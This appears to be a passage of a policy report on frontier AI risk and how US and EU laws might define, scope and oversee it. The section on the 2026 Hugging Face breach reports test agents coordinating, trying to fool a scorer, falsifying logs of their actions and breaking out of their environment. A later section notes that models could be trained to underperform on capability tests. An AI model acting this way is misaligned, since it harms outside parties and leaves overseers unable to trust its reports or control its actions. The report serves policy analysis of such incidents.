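Agreement among rivals makes some selfish explanations less likely. OpenAI has no reason to support a rule designed to help Anthropic at its expense, yet Altman, Hassabis and Musk all said they agreed with Amodei. But the four company heads did not reach that view independently. They read the same research and hire from one another, and three of them were responding to the fourth. Their statements are therefore weaker evidence than four independent ones, which at a ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 16 and leave the doubter at 64 per cent. The four also share an interest in keeping newcomers out. Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree on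 limiting what they produce, because such agreements tend to raise prices.

The same skepticism applies to people who play down the danger. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has described AI's risks as overblown, and he and Trump agreed during a podcast recording on 14 September that there was too much alarm. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, who would buy them more slowly if they slowed their work.

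### The attack on Hugging Face

Anyone who discounts all these speakers can look at what AI agents have done. In 2026 a series of hacks by agents became public, the largest being OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the breach at OpenAI's invitation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking problems and launched tens of thousands of agents that should have worked in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack. Many of the agents had problems that, by mistake, were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they looked for a way to cheat.

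METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. An early account in Fortune (2026) had said they were searching Hugging Face for answers. The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

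OpenAI did not learn of the attack until 20 July, about a week after it peaked, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

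This is strong evidence that hundreds of agents can work together towards a goal nobody gave them and tamper with the evidence without a leading developer noticing. Most accounts of how people might lose control of AI include these steps. But the agents were trying to get a better test score, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that they sought lasting power or meant to hurt anyone. OpenAI also acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to determine whether agents would do something worse under other circumstances.

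Sceptics can read the case as a lapse by one company. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. On this reading, OpenAI gave powerful hacking tools an impossible task and an insecure container, and ordinary engineering can fix both. OpenAI, however, concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Better containment would probably have stopped this attack, but the agents would still have tried to cheat. The absence of malice is also limited reassurance, because the older arguments about catastrophe required only indifference.

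METR's report is more independent than a company's statement, but it still depended on OpenAI. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned remedies. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and said these agents were often unreliable. METR also said that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some of its editorial decisions.

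The doubter should not count the attack and the September warning as separate evidence of danger, because Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for the warning. A doubter who has already taken the attack into account should raise their estimate of the danger only because of what else Amodei knows, such as how far Anthropic's models have sped up the company's research.

### What researchers believe

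In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a Californian research group, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The largest survey, in 2023, received answers from 2,778 people, about 15 per cent of those contacted. The median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of such an outcome at 10 per cent or more. But about two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

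These answers count against the idea that companies invented the fear to sell products, because the median researcher already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent in 2016, years before ChatGPT. The doubter who started at 10 per cent may have been more worried than the typical researcher, depending on what "seriously dangerous" means.

The surveys are poor evidence of the true probability. When AI Impacts asked a separate group about extinction or loss of power caused by people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10 per cent. An outcome with one specified cause cannot be more likely than the same outcome from any cause, so either the wording affected the answers or the groups happened to differ. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply. Skill at building AI systems does not necessarily make someone good at forecasting how those systems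 will affect society, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has past cases to learn from when making such forecasts.

### What the international reports found

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its contributors included people who do not expect disaster, such as Kapoor, who was one of the writers, and Narayanan, who was a senior adviser. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed drafts.

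They concluded that some risks are already causing documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. Criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, though there is limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. They thought progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. They also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments that closely resembles Collingridge's.

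The report supports the claim that the danger is real enough to study and prepare for, but it gives legislators no agreed probability of catastrophe and recommends no policy. It also relies partly on information from AI companies. Some of its evidence that attackers use AI in real cyber operations comes from the companies' security analyses, and the companies ran the tests that could not rule out that AI could help with biological weapons.

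The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, published a similar assessment in November. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) found that misuse, false information and failures in critical systems were already doing considerable harm, but that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe "remain insufficiently understood". Contributors included Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, which have no obvious reason to help Anthropic capture an American regulator, though Chinese companies might gain if American ones slowed down. The assessment also examined how well 24 countries had prepared and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most of these governments may therefore have to rely on a company or a victim to tell them about the next attack.

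## Whether a law can define what it covers

A duty to report incidents or hire an auditor binds nobody until the statute specifies which companies and systems it covers. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, advised legislators against using the term "AI" to define that scope. He drew six requirements for a legal definition from European and American law. A definition should include only what needs regulating, include all of it, and be precise. It should also be understandable to non-experts, easy to apply with the information people usually have, and able to survive technical change. He found that existing definitions of AI fail the first three requirements. For example, they cover programs that only play games, and many compare machines with human intelligence, which is hard to define.

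Schuett argues that legislators should start from the risk and name the techniques, applications or capabilities that cause it. American bills on frontier AI mostly define what they cover by the amount of computation used in training, often combined with the developer's size or spending. Other laws and proposals define it by what a model can do in tests, or by what people use it for.

### Counting operations

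The compute threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and the Sanders-Casar bill, and 10^26 in the Risk Evaluation Act and the FRONTIER Act. Under the EU's Act, exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses a "systemic risk". The company must notify the European Commission but may argue that its model is less capable than would be expected from the compute used. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

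For most language models, engineers can estimate the computation with a short formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the developer corrects the model. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the usual American one. Epoch AI has published estimates for many other models.

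| Model | Released | Epoch AI's estimate, in operations | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | About 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | About 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | About 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

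Few comparable estimates exist for the closed models of 2026 because their developers do not publish the number of weights or tokens. A regulator could demand these figures, but outsiders could do little to check them.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that the law can apply before a model exists, because the developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. Biometric Update noted that computation is also easier to observe than capability, but that some high-risk systems might fall below the threshold. A small model that designs proteins could be more dangerous than a large one that writes essays. To allow for such models, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump has since revoked the order.

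A threshold can also cover too much. The Risk Evaluation Act applies to any AI system above its threshold, so it would cover a very large weather-forecasting program. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by covering only "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. But it counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. On one reading, a start-up that spent $100 adjusting somebody else's published model might therefore have trained a frontier model and owe the government a report. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the start-up would generally count as a new provider only if its changes took more than a third as much computation as the original training.

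The easiest way to avoid a compute threshold is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with far less computation. The preamble to the European Act counts the operations used to produce such training data. The definition of a frontier model in the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not the production of data. The bill's drafters evidently knew about distillation, since an emergency order would normally extend to models trained largely on a suspended model's outputs.

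The training total also does not increase when a model computes for longer before it answers or when more copies of it run. One agent would count the same as the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face in July.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Suppose that the amount needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After *t* years, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes

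10^26 ÷ 3^*t*

which is 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss a developer who reproduced the capability two years later, and by the third year the European threshold would miss it too.

It is uncertain how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated from language models of the previous decade that it had halved about every eight months, or fallen a little under threefold a year. Their 95 per cent interval for the halving time ran from five months to 14, equivalent to falls of about 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. A drop from 10^26 operations to 10^25 for the same capability would take less than 17 months at the fastest rate in that range and almost four years at the slowest. In January 2025 Amodei suggested a rate of about fourfold a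 year.

DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after the original GPT-4, outperformed it on many standard tests with about a sixth of the computation. This suggests, as a rough estimate, that computational efficiency improved at least 2.8-fold a year, though a single pair of models is weak evidence.

How a computation threshold should change over time depends on the danger the law is meant to address. If legislators fear that a novice could make a biological weapon, a model that can help is dangerous whoever trains it and however little computation they use, so the threshold should fall. If they fear that people will lose control of the most capable systems, a fixed threshold may continue to cover those systems, because the leading developers have tended to use more computation for each generation. But it would also come to cover too much, since cheaper chips would let ordinary companies cross it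 with models well behind the most advanced. A legislature worried about both dangers would have reason to lower the threshold for the first and raise it for the second.

### Who may move the line

Of these measures, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) leaves the most to officials. The secretary of homeland security would have to redefine by rule which companies and technology the act covers, first within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

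| Law or bill | Who changes the threshold | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Congress | The secretary of energy proposes a new definition, which takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Regulation after public comment, with a review at least every two years |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Secretary of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Yearly adjustment |
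| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | Yearly rule |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block |

A joint resolution goes through both chambers and then to the president, like a bill. Legislators would keep full control under the Risk Evaluation Act, but a secretary who discovered a dangerous model below the threshold might wait years for permission to test it. The yearly adjustment in the Sanders-Casar bill is much faster, but it gives one official great power, because the threshold determines which companies must stop work during the pause. Unless the statute limited the changes, a secretary who disliked the pause could raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^28 and exempt almost every company.

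The FRONTIER Act oddly lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, although their stated purpose is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but these usually make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. If the Under Secretary found in 2028 that models trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations could help a novice make a weapon, only Congress could bring them within the law. The restriction does assure small companies that officials cannot extend the law to them by lowering the thresholds, which may have helped win votes for the bill.

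The European Commission can set a new threshold without waiting for a new law, but the Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Congress could not copy this exactly, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision on its own. To overturn a rule, Congress must pass a measure that the president can veto, and the president's own appointee will usually have written the rule. A statute could come close to the EU's arrangement by letting an agency move the threshold within a fixed range, perhaps from 10^25 to 10^27, and leaving any change beyond that to Congress.

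### Measured capability

A law could avoid going out of date by covering models based on what they can do, as Warner's Secure AI Act would. This targets the danger more directly but is harder to apply. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps the engineers who repair them as much as the criminals who exploit them, so a test of cyber ability will also cover useful defensive tools. It will miss any ability that nobody thought to test or that the model conceals. A company could also keep a model outside the law by training it to do badly on a known test, or by testing it without the tools it would have when deployed.

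Secret tests make this kind of cheating harder, which is one argument for the classified tests in Trump's June order. But a company cannot obey a law if it cannot tell that the law applies. Official designation solves this problem, because the company's duties begin only when an official tells it that its model is covered.

A capability trigger also comes too late to govern the start of training, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. And if the law requires tests only for dangerous models, someone must test a model to find out whether the requirement applies. Legislators can avoid this circularity by using the amount of computation to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what the law requires next. Small models with dangerous abilities would still be exempt unless officials could also order tests of them.

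### The size of the developer

Accountants can measure a company's revenue and spending far more reliably than engineers can measure a model's abilities. The FRONTIER Act bases its upper tiers on revenue and spending, using figures that are recalculated each month. Because a company must also have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, a rich retailer with a small chatbot is not covered. But a large company with a harmless frontier model would face the same heavy duties as one with a dangerous model.

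The revenue condition leaves out some companies that spend heavily and sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and it would do nothing else until then. A company that followed such a plan could spend $10 billion and remain outside the upper tiers because it would not have earned $50 million. It would have to file only the basic reports, without publishing a framework or undergoing an audit. Congress could close this gap by applying the upper tiers to any company that meets the spending test, whatever its revenue.

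A company could avoid a size test by splitting itself up, so the bill adds together the figures of a developer and its affiliates. However, it defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court might well include such subsidiaries anyway, but adding "directly or" before that phrase would remove the doubt. The accounting rule is more carefully drafted, since spending counts whether the company expenses it immediately or spreads it over several years.

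### Systems without a fixed purpose

The European Act originally regulated AI mainly by its use. It bans a few uses and applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, which are either part of a regulated product or intended by their makers for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. This works well for a program that marks school exams, because officials can say in advance what it should do and whom it could hurt.

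Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act fits AI agents badly. They say it tacitly assumes that a system has identifiable boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that makers and users have clearly separate responsibilities. An agent plans its own steps, uses other companies' software and changes its behaviour as it goes along.

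Their opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in the company's office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and offered to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Selling snacks is not on any list of high-risk uses, and the losses were trivial. But a company could give the same agent access to its bank account the next day without anyone building or selling a new system.

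A use trigger can also cover too much. A simple program for sorting job applications may be high-risk under the European Act because recruitment is a listed area, while a far more capable general assistant is not. Companies can try to avoid the trigger by declaring that their product is not meant for recruitment. The Act limits this by taking into account a company's advertising as well as its instructions, and by shifting duties to customers who use a system for a high-risk purpose.

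Late in the negotiations, European lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply however people use the models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, proposing to regulate the largest frontier developers as businesses rather than regulate models one at a time. A developer exists before its model has any use, and it remains responsible while the model changes. A law that covers the company can therefore apply to training, security and internal experiments, including the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

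This avoids guessing what an agent will do, but it helps little when harm depends on somebody else's choices. If a small firm builds a trading agent on a frontier model and gives it control of clients' money, the firm is not a frontier developer, and the model's maker may not know what the firm has done. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. Even with a law that covers developers, legislators still need ordinary rules on negligence and finance to cover the developers' customers.

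### What a court could decide

OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced his ban, as Axios noted. A court could find out whether Astra's training exceeded 10^26 operations by ordering OpenAI to produce its training records, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether Astra is a superintelligence.

The sponsors had narrowed their definition by 23 September, when their announcement in Orlando Advocate required a system to exceed human performance across "most domains", not just match it across a broad range. "Most" is easier for a court to apply than "a broad range" because it means a majority, but the court still needs a list of domains and has to know which people to compare the system with.

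Suppose experts choose 100 mental tasks, and Astra does better than the average adult at 85 of them, better than the average professional at 60, and better than the best specialist at 15. Astra is a superintelligence by the first two comparisons but falls far short by the third. The defence would call its own experts, whose list would give more weight to tasks Astra does badly, such as managing a difficult project for a year.

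Nobody can directly test for the ban's other criterion, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, and experts who tried to infer it from smaller tests would disagree with each other. The first summary by Sanders and Casar also mentioned "undermining" the American government, which might have covered any system good at political persuasion. The later announcement mentions only overthrowing the government.

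These doubts could matter constitutionally, because a violator could go to prison for 20 years. Under a 1926 Supreme Court decision, which Schuett quotes, a law is invalid if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". In 2015 the court struck down part of a sentencing law that applied to crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then decide how much risk was too much, with little guidance on either question. A ban on exceeding people in "most domains" similarly doesn't specify what to measure or which people to compare against. Requiring recklessness would protect a developer who honestly misjudged the limit, but developers still wouldn't know where the limit was. The department could make it clear by publishing a list of tests and passing scores before anyone could be prosecuted.

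The U.S. Senate text of the Risk Evaluation Act defines superintelligence in more detail, with three conditions that a system must meet together. It must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The last condition is so heavily qualified that many agents able to write software might meet it. This does little harm, because the definition only guides the department's studies and advice to Congress, and no company is fined for meeting it.

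Neither the Risk Evaluation Act nor the FRONTIER Act defines AGI, which seems wise given Microsoft and OpenAI's experience with the term. Some of Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The companies had reportedly agreed on a test based on $100 billion in profits. A court could apply that test easily, but it measures commercial success more than intelligence. In October 2025 the companies agreed instead that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

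The FRONTIER Act's definition of "catastrophic risk" is easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Afterward, a court can check whether there were 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Beforehand, it has to decide whether Astra creates a "foreseeable and material" risk of such harm, and the bill leaves unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is material. Judges are used to this kind of question because companies must already disclose material risks to investors, and in 2015 the Supreme Court distinguished estimates based on real conduct from estimates about an imaginary case. The definition would therefore probably survive a legal challenge, especially where the penalty is only a fine.

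Its details could still produce strange results. Information does not count if it is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a court might have to compare Astra's answers with the contents of a university library. A fall in share prices does not count as damage to property. The harm must also come from a single incident. If agents stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 2,000 separate incidents, each far too small to count as catastrophic.

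## What legislators can do, and what stops them

Once legislators have decided whom a law should cover, they still have to pass it. They can also leave the details to an agency and supervise it, order people to testify, pay for independent expertise, and give a statute an expiry date so that a later legislature has to reconsider it. Congress has used all of these powers on other subjects, with mixed success, but has barely begun to use them on frontier AI.

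### Getting a bill through the committees

Congress can pass an AI law when most members want one. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and no senator objected. But the bill had advantages that a frontier safety law mostly lacks: victims could speak for it, the president's wife campaigned for it, and it required almost nothing of the companies that train models.

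The House's rules were the first obstacle to the June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan. The Speaker refers a bill to every committee whose subjects it touches, and the draft covered research funding, school curricula, cybersecurity and workers as well as frontier models, so it faced as many as eight committees. A committee chair can block a bill by leaving it off the agenda. If each of eight committees independently had an 80 per cent chance of approving the draft, the chance that all of them would approve it is 0.8^8, or about 17 per cent.

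Splitting the draft into 11 bills let the committees work at the same time and prevented one delay from holding up everything, but the sponsors lost some bargaining power. A member who dislikes audits might accept them in a package that also pays for research in their district, but can vote for the research alone once the two are separate. Obernolte told Saxena in September that the bills could be recombined for a single vote in December.

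Even a bill that leaves committee needs floor time, which the majority's leaders control. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, but they could not make him do it. A majority of the House can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, as members did in November 2025 over the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, though few petitions get enough signatures.

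Some Democrats want a select committee that would deal with AI as a whole. Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster discussed one in September with Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, according to Hindustan Times. Jeffries, who will probably become Speaker in January, had not ruled it out by October. Lau and colleagues note that in November the news site Semafor reported that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. Chairs decide which bills on a subject get a hearing, so anyone who cares about the subject has to deal with them, and few would willingly give up that power over AI just as it becomes important.

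The House has created select committees both with and without the power to write bills. In 2002 it set one up to write the law creating the Department of Homeland Security. The ordinary committees sent recommendations, the select committee put together a single bill, and the president signed the final law about five months after the House received his proposal. A select committee on global warming, created in 2007, could hold hearings but could not write bills, because the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee had fought to keep that power. An AI committee like the 2007 one would inform members and attract publicity, but bills would still go to the same eight committees.

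### Delegating to an agency

Congress often leaves technical limits to an agency. In 1970 it told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on common air pollutants that would protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978. Thirty years later, after much more research on how lead harms children, it cut the limit by 90% without a new statute. An AI agency could tighten a testing standard in the same way.

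Congress supervises agencies through hearings, budgets and the Senate's vote on the people who run them. But an agency can fail to carry out a law by doing nothing. Zoe Lofgren, who expects to chair the House Science Committee, says agencies have withheld money that Congress told them to spend. She proposes laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent" (FedScoop, *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*).

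A statute can also specify what happens if officials miss a deadline. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could release the model. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an administration that disliked the law could defeat it by leaving the reviewers' posts empty.

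Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's view of its own powers. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) cites a law that let the Department of Energy set standards for "small electric motors". The department applied the phrase to motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers objected that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule.

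In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only so far as it persuades them. If Congress told developers to take "reasonable" precautions, and an agency ruled that these included testing for deception, a developer could ask a judge to reject that interpretation.

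The ruling also weakens the argument that existing agencies can manage AI without new law. The Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive" practices dates from 1938, and when the agency applies that wording to AI, it now risks a lawsuit that it is more likely to lose.

Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so expressly. Before the ruling, LawAI suggested that a statute could expressly grant the Commerce Department discretion to define "frontier model". A court would then decide only whether the department had stayed within that discretion. The Supreme Court accepted in its opinion that statutes may delegate in this way. But since 2022 it has required clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance, and an order to shut down a leading model might well be one.

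### Experts or elected members

At the hearing that led to *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan worried that ending deference to agencies would make it harder for the government to deal with AI. Supporters of delegation say that agencies know more than judges and can act faster than Congress. Both points apply strongly to frontier models, which sometimes have abilities their makers did not expect. Congress has spent years failing to pass its first frontier safety law, so it is unlikely to update a list of tests every few months.

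The case for keeping the main decisions with elected members is that experts can estimate a risk but have no special right to decide how much of it the public should bear. Voters can remove a representative who gets that wrong, but not the director of CAISI. Delegation also gives power to the president's appointees, so a Democrat who votes to let the commerce secretary stop dangerous models is relying on Trump's secretary to do it.

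The 1970 law on air pollution offers a way to divide the work between Congress and an agency. Congress left the limits on lead and other pollutants to the EPA, but the statute itself required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons within about five years. Members thus decided for themselves how much trouble and expense the car industry should bear. The deadline later slipped, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. In an AI law, Congress could similarly decide whether officials may block a release, who has to prove what, and how much risk is too much, while leaving the choice of tests to an agency.

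The FRONTIER Act partly does the reverse. Congress would set the compute threshold, a technical figure, while a private verification organisation would decide how much weight to give a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk.

### Compelling testimony and documents

In 2015 a Senate subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed documents from the head of Backpage, a classified advertising website. When he refused to comply, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to take him to court. A judge ordered him to hand over the documents, which showed that Backpage had edited advertisements to conceal signs of crime. In 2018, about two and a half years after the subpoena, Congress made it easier to sue and prosecute such sites.

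Senator Hawley began his inquiry into OpenAI more gently, with a letter that did not compel a reply. On 9 September 2026, as chair of a subcommittee on disaster management, he sent Altman 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face and asked for answers by 1 October. OpenAI responded publicly that it had already investigated and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. House members had earlier asked for the company's incident logs by 24 August and received some of them a week late. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) expressed doubt that Hawley would do better, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.

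Hawley's questions show what the power to compel evidence could add to METR's voluntary investigation. He complained that METR's investigators had been unable to question the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity. He also accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR's assessment did not determine when the company found out. Internal messages could probably settle the matter, but a company has little reason to volunteer embarrassing ones.

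At a hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told the subcommittee that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. He asked for more public reporting of incidents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the senators did not agree on what to do next. Hawley proposed a bill to make companies liable for agents they design recklessly. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he did so without knowing whether AI threatened humanity's existence.

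At about the same time, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The company said it looked forward to providing information.

Democrats will control congressional subpoenas from 3 January 2027. Subpoenas work better against companies than against the administration, which can claim that its internal advice is confidential. The Justice Department also decides whether to prosecute people who defy Congress. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) reports that the White House counsel has already warned Robert Garcia, who will probably chair the House Oversight Committee, that his planned investigations could amount to "blatant criminality".

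Committees also have limited time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists promises for late November that mostly concern other matters, such as Nvidia's chip sales to China and the president's part in reinstating its chief executive. Democrats have also signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, but the Nvidia affair is a more familiar kind of scandal and may get attention first.

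### Free speech and compelled reports

A statute can require every developer to report regularly, without a subpoena each time. But the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. Governments can usually require a business to state plain facts about what it sells, as on a food label. Judges are much stricter about laws that require a company to give its opinion.

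In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states blocked parts of two California laws on this ground. One required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give the assessment to the state's attorney general on request. The court thought the second law was probably unconstitutional even though the public would not see the assessments.

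A law requiring a developer to report that its agents left a test environment and entered another company's computers should be fairly safe in court, because the report is a statement of fact. A developer's judgement of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe looks more like an opinion. Supporters of disclosure can reply that the Californian cases concerned what people may read and say online, while these reports concern weapons and break-ins. They can also point out that companies have long had to describe serious risks to their investors. Congress could put the factual duties and the risk assessments in separate sections, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other.

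### Where members get their knowledge

Congress once had its own experts on technology. The Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, had about 140 permanent staff and studied whatever the committees asked it to. In 1983 it reviewed the research on lie detectors and found very little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them that way. A new Republican majority closed the office in 1995 to save roughly $22 million a year. Its critics had complained that it was slow and repeated work done elsewhere. Many of its studies did take more than a year, which would be too long for most questions about frontier models. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since built up a technology team, but members still rely heavily on outsiders.

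The AI Kill Switch Act contains the sort of mistake that expert staff could catch. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Yet according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

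In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine private forums where company heads, academics and campaigners could quickly teach senators about AI. At the November forum on privacy and liability, LawAI recommended holding developers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from biological weapons. In May 2024 the four senators published a road map that called for at least $32 billion in federal spending on AI and left most of the lawmaking to the committees. Congress has done little to follow it up, according to Scripps News. The forums had no power to send a bill to the floor, and the committee chairs had no duty to act on the road map.

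The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, formed on 19 November 2026, has a similar weakness, because a caucus is a group of members with a shared interest and cannot issue subpoenas or amend bills. It has so far produced only plans. It intends to brief members quickly after an incident, endorse bills from both parties and give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). Eight of its 29 founders are Republicans, which *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) called notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Members will find it easier to agree on briefings than on bills, because they include Casar, who wants a ban on superintelligence, and Obernolte, who does not.

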